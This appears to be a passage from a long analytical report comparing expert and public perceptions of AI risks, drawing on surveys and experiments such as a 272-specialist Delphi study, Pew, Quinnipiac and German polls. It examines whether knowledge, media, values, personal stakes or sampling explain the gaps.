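Quinnipiac asked people whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent chose humans and 33% chose autonomous agents, with most of the rest offering no opinion. This is Quinnipiac's most useful result for comparing priorities, because respondents had to choose between the two dangers, so their general level of worry can't affect the answer much.

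### The top three concerns of 272 specialists

Those polls of the public had no matching group of experts. The closest expert ranking comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of 272 specialists from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own, over three rounds from September to November 2025. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk, so they are experts on AI's dangers more than on building AI. Some nominated themselves, which may favour people who are already worried.

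Participants chose the three domains, from a list of 24, that they were most concerned would cause harm by 2030.

| Risk | Chosen among top three, % |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8 |
| Power centralization | 23.5 |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1 |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6 |

If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5%. The top risk received about twice that, well short of a majority. Somewhat more than 200 people completed all three rounds, so each share has a margin of error of about six points, and the order of these five risks could easily differ in another sample.

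As with the UCL answers, the ranking also depends on how the risks were divided into categories. The two categories about false or manipulated information would probably have come first if they had been combined. Loss of control also falls under more than one category. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and self-proliferation, whether the harm comes from a malicious person, a misaligned system or an accident. AI misalignment is a separate category, so the 21.6% is not a measure of the experts' concern about loss of control.

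The same specialists also estimated the severity of each risk they knew about by dividing 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Assuming no new safeguards, they gave dangerous capabilities an average 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, compared with 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18.0% for power centralization and about 17% for misalignment. A risk's rank could depend heavily on the question, as overreliance on AI was eighth among the top concerns but 20th of the 24 risks by severity.

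Even with practical, affordable safeguards in place, experts who specialise in AI risk put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for five risks, including "inequality and unemployment" at 11%. They may therefore take economic harm more seriously than Pew's experts, who ranked job loss last, although "inequality and unemployment" covers more than jobs.

These probabilities aren't directly comparable to LEAP's much lower 1% for a catastrophe by 2030 with rapid progress, because the two studies define "catastrophic" differently. The Delphi threshold was more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. LEAP's was about 800 million deaths. A cyberattack could meet the Delphi threshold through financial losses without killing anyone.

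LEAP's smaller event, which covers any AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, allows a fairer comparison because its financial threshold is similar. LEAP's experts gave it a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it happened at all, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 16% chance by 2031. The Delphi specialists gave 21.5% to a much deadlier or equally costly outcome from just one of their 24 risks. They seem more pessimistic, perhaps because they were rating their own specialities.

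Some of the difference may come from the method. Saeri and colleagues report means, which are usually higher than medians for unlikely events. People who must divide 100 points among five boxes may also put some in every box, and an even split would give each box 20%. That may partly explain why all 24 risks had an estimated chance of catastrophe of at least 5% even with safeguards.

### Concerned, likely and in the top three

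The percentages in these surveys measure different things, so a person with consistent views can appear alarmed in one poll and relaxed in another. Suppose a woman thinks AI has a 2% chance of causing human extinction and is almost certain to cause a great deal of fraud, political lying and unemployment. She could tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned about human survival, because even a 2% chance of everyone dying is frightening, and tell Politico that the risk is very small. If a third poll asked for her top three concerns over the next five years, she might leave extinction out, and the poll would not record her view of it.

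Before the event, 93% of the Harvard audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but only 57% put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 40% or more. So at least 36% wanted to make the risk a priority while putting the chance below 40%. In a national poll in 2023, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement about priorities, but that doesn't mean 70% expected a disaster.

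Whether the public is more worried than experts, and by how much, depends on the question. The public gave lower odds than LEAP's experts of a moderately large disaster, gave odds of extinction between those of experts and superforecasters, and was more likely than Pew's experts to expect major harm. Comparing Quinnipiac's 73% with the Delphi study's 21.6% therefore doesn't show that the public is over three times as worried as experts.

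Rankings within each group are safer to compare, although the evidence is thin. The German public ranked loss of control higher than the German experts did. Agreement is firmer on deliberate misuse, which came first for both German groups and in the UCL researchers' open answers. Weapons and cyberattacks narrowly led the Delphi list, and Quinnipiac's respondents chose human misuse over autonomous AI. So much of the public can fear AI that acts on its own and still, like many experts, worry more about how people will use it.

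## Whether knowledge or media exposure explains the gaps

When the public fears something that experts consider fairly safe, a common explanation is that the public knows less about it. According to this knowledge-deficit explanation, lay people would agree with experts if they knew more. Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008), in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, trace the idea to research from the 1980s, which found that Americans and Europeans knew little textbook science. Scientists and governments feared at the time that public suspicion of science would lead to funding cuts, and ignorance seemed to explain it.

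If knowledge explains the gaps, informed people should think better of a technology and also think more like experts. For AI, these two predictions can conflict. The German experts surveyed by Brauner and colleagues saw less risk than the public in driverless cars but more risk in AI that favours certain groups of people. Both predictions imply that informed lay people should worry less about driverless cars. They should also worry less about favouritism if knowledge makes them think better of AI, but more if it makes them think like experts.

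Only the second effect could explain why the two groups rank risks differently. Most studies of knowledge measure a general attitude or a single fear, so they test gaps in the level of concern much better than gaps in ranking.

### People who know more about science

Allum and colleagues tested the explanation on 193 national surveys conducted in 40 countries from 1989 to 2004. Respondents had judged whether statements such as "lasers work by focusing sound waves" were true, and had given opinions on science in general or on particular fields, including nuclear power and genetically modified food. The researchers ran the same analysis on every survey, controlling for age, gender and education, and combined the 499 results.

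People who knew more scientific facts had slightly more favourable attitudes to science in general. This relationship varied little between countries, and *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) later found it in 143 of 144 countries. The knowledge-deficit explanation therefore has some support, but a small correlation leaves most disagreement unexplained. A correlation of 0.2, for example, would mean knowledge accounts for 4% of the variation in attitudes.

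The relationship also varied more between technologies than between countries. Allum and colleagues describe an earlier British study in which people who knew more science were more favourable to science in general but less favourable to research on human embryos. In another study, well-informed people held both the most positive and the most negative views of agricultural biotechnology. Knowledge may therefore make opinions firmer without moving them in the same direction. The surveys did not cover AI, where the relationship could resemble that for science in general or that for the more contentious fields.

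### People who know more about AI

Some studies of AI support the knowledge-deficit explanation. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2020 comparison of computer science students with the general public, which concluded that education increases trust in AI and reduces perceived risk. They also cite a 2024 study in which people who were more familiar with AI trusted it more. But computer science students may have liked the technology before they studied it, and people who trust AI may become familiar with it by using it more.

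Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) provide a better test in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, because they measured what people knew instead of asking how much they thought they knew. In one of their studies, 1,000 online participants took a 17-question test of their knowledge about AI and rated four fears from 1 to 7, including that AI will turn against humans and that it will make them obsolete.

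People with higher scores were less afraid of AI and thought it was more capable, like the experts in Pew's and the German surveys. But each additional correct answer was associated with only 0.09 points less fear. The average score was about 12.5, so someone with a perfect score would be only about 0.4 points less afraid than the average participant. Knowledge of this kind could explain a small part of the public's greater fear, but probably not most of it.

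The study is better known for its other finding, that people who know less about AI are keener to use it. Tully and colleagues think this is because AI seems more magical to people who don't know how it works, especially when it does something that seems to require human qualities, such as writing a funny story. For tasks that did not seem to require such qualities, people who knew more were keener on AI.

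In the study of 1,000 people, those who knew less about AI were more afraid of it but also slightly more open to AI products. A researcher who measured only willingness to use AI could easily conclude that they were the least worried.

Even the link between lower AI literacy and greater use is narrower than the title suggests. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalysed another of the studies, in which 401 people reported how often they had used five kinds of AI tool. For people whose AI literacy was one standard deviation higher, the odds of having used tools such as image generators or health apps were about a third lower. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the odds were only 6% lower, a difference that chance could easily explain. The link with writing assistants was stronger under a different set of control variables, so the evidence for that link is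 unstable.

Other studies find the opposite or no clear relationship. *Public Perceptions of ChatGPT* (Lee, Chung and colleagues, 2024) found that people who knew more about ChatGPT tended to see AI as riskier, as did people with more education and greater interest in politics. Brauner and colleagues say this challenges the knowledge-deficit explanation and suggest that such people may approach AI more critically.

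*The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation* (Yan, Morrow and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,000 US adults in August 2023 about AI and the 2024 presidential election. People who could name the latest version of ChatGPT had about a third lower odds of being concerned about AI misinformation, but this difference could be due to chance. One question about a version number is also a poor test of knowledge, so the result is only weak evidence that knowledge doesn't matter. Using AI tools made almost no difference to the odds of being concerned.

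These results may conflict less than they seem to. Tully and colleagues asked about dramatic outcomes, such as AI turning against humans, while Lee's study concerned a product that people already use. Perhaps knowledge makes the dramatic outcomes seem less likely and the ordinary failures more likely. If so, informed lay people would differ from the rest of the public as the German experts did, fearing loss of control less and worrying about bias more. To check this, a study would need to test people's knowledge and then have them rate a long list of risks.

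Testing whether knowledge explains the gaps would also require a quiz that does not count worry as ignorance. For *Understanding public perceptions of revolutionary technology*, Wen and Chen asked 502 people in Taiwan 16 questions about AI in February 2020. They concluded that knowledge and science news shaped views of present-day AI more than political ideology did. But respondents lost a mark if they thought AI could already "take over the world", and the measure of perceived risk included whether AI would threaten human society. Fear of AI could therefore lower a person's score and create a link between ignorance and perceived risk.

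On the same test, people earned a point for thinking AI could replace human jobs and another for thinking it could carry out surveillance. Both answers are reasonable, but job loss and surveillance are also two of the main worries that surveys ask about. The effect of "knowledge" on worry could therefore depend on which questions the test includes.

### The Harvard event

Comparing people who know more with people who know less can't show that knowledge changed anyone's mind. A better approach is to survey the same people before and after giving them information. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of this kind, conducted with an audience at Harvard University on March 11, 2026.

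The event began with a talk of about 13 minutes by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions. About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match the before and after answers of 89.

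The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people didn't change their answer, but 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The table groups the audience by how much they said they had already heard about arguments that AI could threaten humanity's existence. It leaves out the one person who had heard nothing.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate, % | Lowered estimate, % | Average change, points |
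|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39 | 10 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22 | 3 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 20 | −4 |

Information can move opinion, especially among newcomers. The knowledge-deficit explanation assumes that it brings the public closer to expert opinion, but it moved this audience further from AI researchers, whose median estimate in 2023 was 5%. Experts disagree about extinction, so the direction of the change may depend on which expert is speaking, and fifteen minutes with a sceptical computer scientist might have lowered the audience's estimates.

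Before the event, newcomers to the arguments gave about the same estimates as everyone else, and familiarity had no significant relation to people's answers. Afterward, the newcomers gave higher estimates than people who knew the arguments well. If knowledge were the main reason people differ about extinction, the two groups should have differed before the event. But everyone there had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, so the newcomers were probably more worried than most people who know little about the subject.

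The ten "experts" in the table said they had expert-level exposure to arguments about existential risk, but they were not necessarily AI experts. Two of them lowered their estimates, which is too few to show that experts as a group became less worried.

The study also had no control group. People who have just listened to a persuasive speaker may give the answer he seems to want, although the survey was anonymous. Soares co-wrote the study. The second survey took place at the event, so it can't show whether the change lasted. The answer choices were broad, and a move from "40–60%" to "60–80%" counted as a rise of 20 points. The change among newcomers is too one-sided to dismiss as chance, but its size is uncertain.

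### What news coverage of AI contains

The public usually learns about AI from the news. If coverage is alarming, it might explain why the public worries more than experts do. A count of alarming articles is not enough to establish this, because readers may have missed the articles or disbelieved them.

News coverage of AI was mostly favourable before ChatGPT. Brauner and colleagues describe a 2017 analysis that found more optimism than pessimism about AI in three decades of New York Times articles, alongside concerns about control and ethics. Wen and Chen cite a study of five large US newspapers in which the number of articles about AI rose from around 100 by the end of 2015 to 800 by 2018, and benefits still outweighed risks in the coverage.

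Brauner and colleagues also cite a 2024 study of European and American newspaper headlines from before and after the launch of ChatGPT. It found that coverage increased and became more negative after the launch, often presenting AI as an opaque force beyond human control. In WIRED magazine, both positive and negative language became more intense over time.

American concern about AI also grew after 2021, so the timing fits a media effect. But people were starting to use AI at work and the systems were becoming more capable, so journalists and their readers may both have been reacting to these developments. To explain a gap between experts and the public, coverage would have to affect the two groups differently. Experts read the news too, and none of these studies measured how much of it they read or whether they believed it.

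### What headlines do to readers

Experiments can separate the effect of media coverage from the effect of the events it describes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They tested the common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation.

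Participants were assigned to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, present harms or benefits, or to read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten these from real news items in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

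The table shows how ratings changed after people read about existential risks, compared with people who read nothing. An asterisk marks changes that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the large number of tests.

| Rating | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
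| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made existential harm seem more plausible, but there is little sign that they reduced concern about present harms. The best evidence that they did is a drop of 0.42 in the May experiment, which narrowly missed significance after correction. The June experiment, which was larger at least in the US, found no drop. The only significant change in views of present harms was an increase, so alarming stories may make people more worried about AI in general.

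In both experiments with the capability question, the headlines raised the rating for existential harm by only about 0.1 more than the rating for present harms. A general increase in alarm would widen the gaps between public and expert ratings but leave the public's ranking of concerns mostly unchanged. In the June experiment, people rated present harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

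The June participants expected existential risks and present harms to have about the same impact. Few people can really believe that biased software would be as serious as a catastrophe for humanity. As with the German ratings of AI destroying humanity, some participants may not have taken the question seriously, or may have rated how bad each kind of harm felt without comparing them.

The headlines had a modest effect, about 7% of the five-point scale. The German public and experts differed by 21% of the scale on the likelihood of losing control of AI. These figures are only roughly comparable because they come from different questions in different countries, but they suggest that one set of headlines could produce perhaps a third of such a gap. Years of coverage might add up to a larger effect, or each story's effect might fade within days. The experiments cannot distinguish between these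 possibilities because participants read the headlines only once.

Hoes and Gilardi's findings also cannot settle the whole argument about distraction. They studied what members of the public believe, but critics of existential-risk stories also worry about what governments and funders do. A minister with one bill to write and a limited budget has to prioritize some harms over others, while a survey respondent can rate them all highly.

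Stories about everyday harms may worry people more than stories about extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. They think people avoid thinking about death and struggle to imagine themselves in stories about extinction. Some of the researchers work for a campaign organisation and were looking for messages that would mobilise people, so their results are more useful for choosing campaign messages than for explaining existing opinion. Still, if stories about lost jobs make people worry more about jobs, news coverage could contribute to the widest gap in Pew's survey.

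### News use and worry about misinformation

Outside experiments, people who encounter AI news more often do seem more worried, at least about misinformation. In the survey by Yan and colleagues, 83.4% of respondents were concerned that AI could spread misinformation during the 2024 election. The odds of being concerned were 28% higher for each step up a seven-step scale of how often people encountered AI news. For a person with an average chance of being concerned, one step would mean a rise from about 83% to 87%.

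People who got AI news from television had 47% higher odds of being concerned, mostly because the relationship was strong among people aged 65 and over. Social media, podcasts and the other sources had no clear relationship with concern. Television news may be more alarming than the other sources, but Yan and colleagues did not examine any broadcasts. Older people who watch a lot of television may also differ from other people their age in ways the survey did not measure.

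The direction of the effect is uncertain too, because people who already worry about AI may follow the news more closely. The researchers also grouped people who said "don't know" with people who were not concerned, and the "don't know" answers made up more than two-fifths of that group. People who rarely follow AI news are probably more likely to have no opinion, so some of the relationship may exist because news helps people form an opinion about AI misinformation, rather than because it makes unconcerned people worry.

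The kind of news people follow may also matter. Wen and Chen cite their earlier research, in which people who regularly followed science news had more faith in AI, while those who regularly followed political news had little trust in the companies behind it. An average effect of "the media" could hide opposite effects of different kinds of coverage.

The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that they expected AI to do more harm than good barely changed between March and September 2026, despite a series of AI incidents that summer. If dramatic news changes opinion, we might expect that share to have risen.

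The incidents may still have changed what people worry about, such as by making loss of control seem more likely, without changing their overall opinion of AI. The alarming answers in other September polls can't show this on their own, because a single poll has no earlier figure for comparison. Even a clear rise would be hard to attribute to the summer's incidents, since other AI safety news broke shortly before the September polls. A survey would provide stronger evidence if it questioned the same people before and after the incidents and recorded who had heard about them.

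### Which gaps fit which explanation

The knowledge explanation fits best where experts are less worried than the public about a particular technical system. The German public gave driverless cars a risk rating of 36, while experts gave them −11, and the gap was slightly wider for AI that flies aeroplanes. Brauner and colleagues cite research suggesting that knowing more about self-driving vehicles increases trust in them, which reduces perceived risk.

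The gap over loss of control is harder to explain. The German groups disagreed mainly about whether it would happen, and knowledge might resolve that disagreement. The lower fear among people with high AI literacy also fits a knowledge explanation. But the Harvard audience became more worried after learning more, and the AI specialists in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave extinction slightly higher odds than the public did. Media exposure may explain part of the gap, since headlines can make existential harm seem more likely.

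The German experts thought AI was likely to favour certain groups, while the public was close to undecided. The knowledge-deficit explanation fits this gap only if learning more about AI can make people more worried about bias. News coverage or evidence of biased systems could well narrow the gap, but none of the studies here tested either possibility.

Knowledge of AI explains the gap over job loss least well. Both German groups expected AI to destroy many jobs, but the public thought this would be worse than the experts did. Understanding how a language model works does not help anyone predict whether a laid-off cashier will find other work, or judge how bad it would be if she didn't. The groups also disagreed about whether AI would create many jobs, but that is partly a question about economics, in which most AI researchers have no special training. News about layoffs might raise public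 concern, but experts can read the same news, so the gap may come more from differences in values and personal stakes.

Neither knowledge nor media exposure easily explains why experts and the public both worry about misinformation. If knowledge generally reduced worry, experts should be less worried about it than the public, but Pew's experts ranked inaccurate information first among their concerns and the public ranked it third. Television news may help explain older Americans' worry, but it seems an unlikely source of the experts' worry. Perhaps people need less expertise to recognise this harm than most others, since someone who has been fooled by a fake photograph has reason to worry about the next one even without knowing how the software made it.

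## Whether values, personal stakes or sampling explain the gaps

The knowledge-deficit explanation attributes the gap between experts and the public to mistakes by the public. But the two groups may differ without either being mistaken, because they want different things from AI or stand to gain and lose different amounts from it. The gap may also come partly from who answers expert surveys, since AI experts differ from the public in gender, ethnicity and education as well as in their knowledge of AI.

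### What each group wants from AI

The most direct evidence on values predates ChatGPT. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) surveyed 743 people chosen to match the US census, 755 crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks, such as labelling data for AI systems) and 175 AI practitioners. Dropping anyone who failed more than one attention check left 516, 607 and 140 people respectively. Respondents picked the five most important values for AI systems from a list of 12: safety, privacy, performance, accountability, transparency, fairness, autonomy, dignity, inclusiveness, solidarity, sustainability and social good.

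Among the public, 76% chose safety, and over 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. The crowdworkers made similar choices, though fewer picked accountability. The practitioners differed more from the public, choosing fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often, and safety and performance less often.

Different values could help explain why American and German experts both ranked bias higher among their concerns than the public did, since people who care more about fairness have more reason to worry about biased systems. But the German experts also thought AI much more likely to favour certain groups, so values may be only part of the reason.

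Respondents also rated seven of the values in four situations, such as a bank screening loan applications and a streaming service recommending films. The practitioners gave lower ratings than the public on average. After allowing for demographics, politics and experience, Jakesch and colleagues found that practitioners rated even fairness slightly less important than the public did, although they put it in their top five more often.

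The make-up of the practitioner group explains some of its lower ratings. Women and Black respondents rated most values as more important than others did, and they made up 40% and 2.2% of the practitioners, compared with 52% and 15% of the public sample. The researchers estimate that this accounts for about 15% of the gap in ratings. Politics mattered more for fairness. Among practitioners, 52% leaned liberal, compared with 26% of the public, which accounts for about 27% of the groups' difference over fairness. Familiarity with machine learning had no clear relation to any of the seven ratings, so these results don't support the knowledge-deficit explanation.

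Most of the difference remains unexplained, and it is smaller than a list of top-five choices suggests. When two values conflicted, all three groups preferred safety to autonomy or transparency, and privacy to performance. They disagreed most when fairness conflicted with performance, for example when treating everyone equally would make a system's predictions less accurate. The public split almost evenly, while the practitioners leaned more towards fairness. Once the researchers controlled for politics and other traits, the practitioners' lean was small enough to be due to chance.

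The practitioner sample was also unusual, since 156 of the 175 came from an open call on Twitter and the rest from mailing lists at one large technology company. People who answer an open call from ethics researchers may care more about fairness than most practitioners do, though that would not explain why they rated the values lower overall.

*From Values to Frameworks* (2026), a later study of people who work on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), criticizes the earlier survey for recording people's choices without their reasons. It examines how practitioners justify their priorities instead. The missing reasons matter for comparisons with the public because two people may both choose "safety" when one is thinking of a wrong diagnosis and the other of a system that nobody can switch off.

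None of the 12 values concerns employment, so this survey cannot test whether values explain the gap over job loss, the widest in the American data. The best evidence that values matter to views on job loss is still the German study, in which the two groups gave job destruction similar risk ratings but disagreed about how bad it would be.

### Trust, and a parallel from nanotechnology

Differences in trust could also explain the gap, even if neither group is ignorant. In *Laypeople's and Experts' Perception of Nanotechnology Hazards*, Siegrist, Keller and colleagues (2007) asked 375 laypeople and 46 experts about 20 uses of nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules). Both groups considered asbestos much riskier than the nanotechnology uses, but laypeople saw more risk in nanotechnology than experts did.

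For both the experts and the public, perceived risk depended on how dreadful an application seemed and on trust in government agencies. Confidence in those agencies was also an important predictor of how much risk individual experts saw. Siegrist told Nanowerk (2007) that the experts trusted agencies more than the public did to protect people's health. This difference in trust could explain part of the gap in perceived risk.

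For AI, the difference in trust looks too small to explain much of the gap between experts and the public. Pew Research Center found that 62% of the American public and 53% of experts had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, while 59% and 55% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. These differences of nine and four points are far smaller than the 39-point gap over whether AI will be good for the country. Trust may still explain why some experts worry more than others.

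The nanotechnology research also shows how much the gap between experts and the public depends on which risks a survey asks about. In a US survey described by TechNewsWorld, 363 leading nanotechnology scientists and engineers were more concerned than the public about health and environmental problems. Dietram Scheufele, who led the study, explained that the scientists meant nobody had done the research, not that they had found problems. Experts may worry more because they know which questions in their field are unanswered.

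### Who expects to benefit

AI experts are more likely than the public to expect AI to benefit them personally. In Pew's surveys, 76% of experts thought increased use of AI was more likely to benefit them than harm them, and 15% thought the opposite. Among the public, 24% expected benefit, 43% expected harm and 33% were unsure. Excluding those who were unsure still leaves a large gap, with 84% of experts and 36% of the public expecting to benefit.

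Experts and the public may both be right about their own prospects, so the gap between them is not necessarily bias. In the survey, 98% of experts had used a chatbot, compared with a third of the public. Among those who had, 61% of experts and 33% of the public found chatbots extremely or very helpful. An engineer who saves an hour a day with AI and a cashier who encounters it in self-checkout machines could both describe their prospects accurately and still disagree about the technology.

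Self-interest could connect these personal stakes to the experts' optimism. A person whose salary, grants or reputation depends on AI has reasons to play down its dangers, and may do so without noticing. But the optimism could also come first, with optimistic people choosing to work on AI and worried people avoiding it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, agreed with the interviewer's suggestion that people who expected harm might not enter the field, and added that they might not have stayed in it.

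The experts' answers about companies could reflect either personal stakes or values. Among experts at colleges and universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. The university experts were almost exactly as distrustful as the public. Company employees may defend their employers out of self-interest, or people who distrust companies may prefer to stay at universities. Employees may also know about safeguards that outsiders cannot see, which would give them good reason to be more confident.

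Industry experts were only somewhat more positive than university experts on other questions. Among industry experts, 63% expected AI to have a good effect on the country and 80% expected to benefit personally, compared with 55% and 75% of university experts. The sample included only about 210 industry experts, so the eight-point difference is barely larger than sampling error and the five-point difference is within it. If an industry salary made people optimistic about AI in general, the differences should be much larger. This weakens the case for self-interest, but only slightly, since academics also have careers that depend on AI.

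Younger and older experts were about equally optimistic, with 57% of those under 30 and 54% of those aged 45 or over expecting AI to be good for the country. If experts became more optimistic as they built careers on AI, or if worried experts steadily left, older experts should be more positive. The similarity suggests that experts are already optimistic when they enter the field or become so soon afterwards. It isn't proof, because the older experts entered a very different field from the one students enter now.

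Research on chemicals also suggests that financial stakes do not fully explain the gaps. *Low Risks, High Public Concern?* (Scholz and Siegrist, 2008) describes a study in which senior managers in the chemical industry worried less than the public about chemical risks. The managers benefit from chemicals, which could explain their lower concern, but toxicologists, who study how chemicals do harm, also rated the risks lower than laypeople did. Farmers and anglers, who have more contact than most people with certain long-lasting pollutants, did not show much concern either. For farmers, this might be because the same chemicals protect their crops.

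Personal stakes could help explain the gap over job loss, since people who expect to gain from AI can more easily accept lost jobs as a consequence of progress. But female experts were less likely than male experts to expect personal benefit (64% against 81%), and Pew found the two groups about equally worried about job loss, which counts against this explanation. The experts also recognized threats to work close to their own, as half of them expected AI to leave fewer jobs for software engineers.

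Researchers would need to follow the same people over time to separate self-interest from self-selection. They could survey students before they choose a specialism and again after they have spent several years in AI or another field, at a company or a university. Self-selection can't fully explain AI researchers' optimism if it rises only after they enter the field. If future AI researchers are already more optimistic than their classmates, some of the difference must come from something other than an interest in protecting a job they already have.

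### What the older comparisons left uncontrolled

A survey can find a gap between experts and the public even if expertise has no effect. Suppose that 40% of men and 60% of women worry about some risk, whether or not they are experts. If 80% of the experts are men and the public is evenly split, 44% of the experts and 50% of the public will worry, and the six-point gap will be due entirely to the larger share of men among the experts.

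Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, examined all nine studies that had compared expert and public judgments of risk. They argued that the early studies had weak methods and that the later ones compared groups that also differed in social and demographic traits known to be associated with risk judgments. They concluded that there was little evidence that experts judge risks differently from the public, or more accurately.

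Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009) re-examined the same studies in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*. They write that the belief that experts judge risk more accurately rests on the 1970s comparison, which included just 15 experts. It is doubtful whether those 15 people knew much about hazards as varied as mountain climbing, nuclear power and spray cans. They also rated 26 of the 30 hazards as riskier than any of the three lay groups did, whereas experts in most later studies saw less risk than the public.

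Wright and colleagues tested the accuracy of life underwriters, who assess how likely applicants for life insurance are to die. The underwriters were no better than students at directly estimating how often various events kill people, and both groups guessed too high. The underwriters did better at judging how many times deadlier one event was than another. The researchers suspect that underwriters learn little from experience because they rarely find out whether a judgment was right, as a customer may die 20 years after the policy was written.

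By that reasoning, AI experts should judge some risks better than others. An engineer who tests systems every week soon learns how often they give false answers or treat groups unequally. Nobody gets that kind of feedback on human extinction, and very few AI researchers get it on unemployment. The experts' lower concern about jobs is therefore weaker evidence that the public's concern is mistaken, though this doesn't show that the public judges those risks better.

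American research from the 1990s found that white men tended to rate many hazards as less risky than white women and people from other ethnic groups did. That difference would distort expert samples more than any other, because most experts in the older studies were probably white men. Only part of the pattern holds for AI. In Pew's public survey, 55% of women and 46% of men were more concerned than excited about AI, as the older research would predict. But white adults were more concerned than other groups, at 54%, compared with 47% of Black adults, 47% of Hispanic adults and 28% of Asian adults.

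### Reweighting the American experts

Men made up 74% of the American experts and women 21%, while the rest gave another answer or none. Male experts were much more positive about AI than female experts, so as a simple check, the table gives the two groups equal weight on seven questions. The last column shows how much of the gap between experts and the public then disappears.

| Question | All experts, % | Male experts, % | Female experts, % | Equal weighting, % | Public, % | Share of gap removed |
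|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the US | 56 | 63 | 36 | 49.5 | 17 | 17% |
| More excited than concerned | 47 | 53 | 30 | 41.5 | 11 | 15% |
| AI will probably benefit me | 76 | 81 | 64 | 72.5 | 24 | 7% |
| Will one day trust AI with important decisions | 51 | 58 | 30 | 44 | 13 | 18% |
| AI will be good for the economy | 69 | 74 | 57 | 65.5 | 21 | 7% |
| AI will be good for the environment | 36 | 43 | 18 | 30.5 | 20 | 34% |
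| Highly concerned about less human connection | 37 | 35 | 45 | 40 | 57 | 15% |

Weighting male and female experts equally lowers the share of experts who think AI will be good for the country from 56% to about 50%. The gap with the public falls from 39 points to about 33, so the experts' gender balance accounts for roughly a sixth of the original gap. This estimate is rough because there were only about 210 female experts, and the figure for them, 36%, has a margin of error of more than six points.

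The answer also depends on which group is reweighted. If the public had the experts' mix of men and women, its figure would rise only from 17% to about 20%, closing about 7% of the gap. The effect is smaller because men and women in the public differ by only 10 points on this question (22% and 12%), while male and female experts differ by 27. Gender can also relate to opinion differently in each group on other subjects. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which surveyed AI researchers and the public, found that female researchers were more likely than male researchers to support protecting the welfare of businesses, with no such difference among the public. Researchers therefore can't use a gender difference from a public poll to correct an expert survey.

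Experts were more positive than the public among both men and women. The share who were positive was 41 points higher among male experts than among men in the public, and 24 points higher among female experts than among women in the public. Female experts were also more likely to be positive than men in the public (36% versus 22%).

Weighting male and female experts equally would leave the 31-point gap on job loss nearly unchanged, because they worried about it about equally. But female experts were far more worried than male experts about bias, the misuse of personal information and inaccurate information. Among the public, most gender differences on these concerns were minimal. Experts and the public were equally worried about bias, at 55%, but women were underrepresented among the experts, and an evenly balanced expert group would have been more worried than the public.

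Ethnicity may explain more of the gaps than gender does. Half of the experts were Asian, 32% were white, 5% were Hispanic and 2% were Black. Pew surveyed too few Black and Hispanic experts to report experts' answers by ethnicity, so only the public's answers can be reweighted. If the public had the experts' ethnic mix, about 24% would expect AI to be good for the country, which removes nearly a fifth of the gap. The share more concerned than excited would fall from 51% to about 39%, which removes a third of the gap with the experts' 15%.

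These figures do not show that ethnicity itself changes people's views of AI. Asian adults in the public survey, who were mostly English speakers, may also have been younger, better educated or more likely to work in technology. For the same reason, the shares for gender and ethnicity can't be added together, and age overlaps with both. If the public had the experts' younger age mix, the share who are more concerned than excited would fall to roughly 45%, but the figure for ethnicity probably already includes some of that drop.

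The mix of employers, by contrast, slightly narrowed the gap with the public, because most of the experts worked at universities, where experts were slightly less positive about AI than those at companies. If half had worked at universities and half at companies, about 59% would have expected AI to be good for the country.

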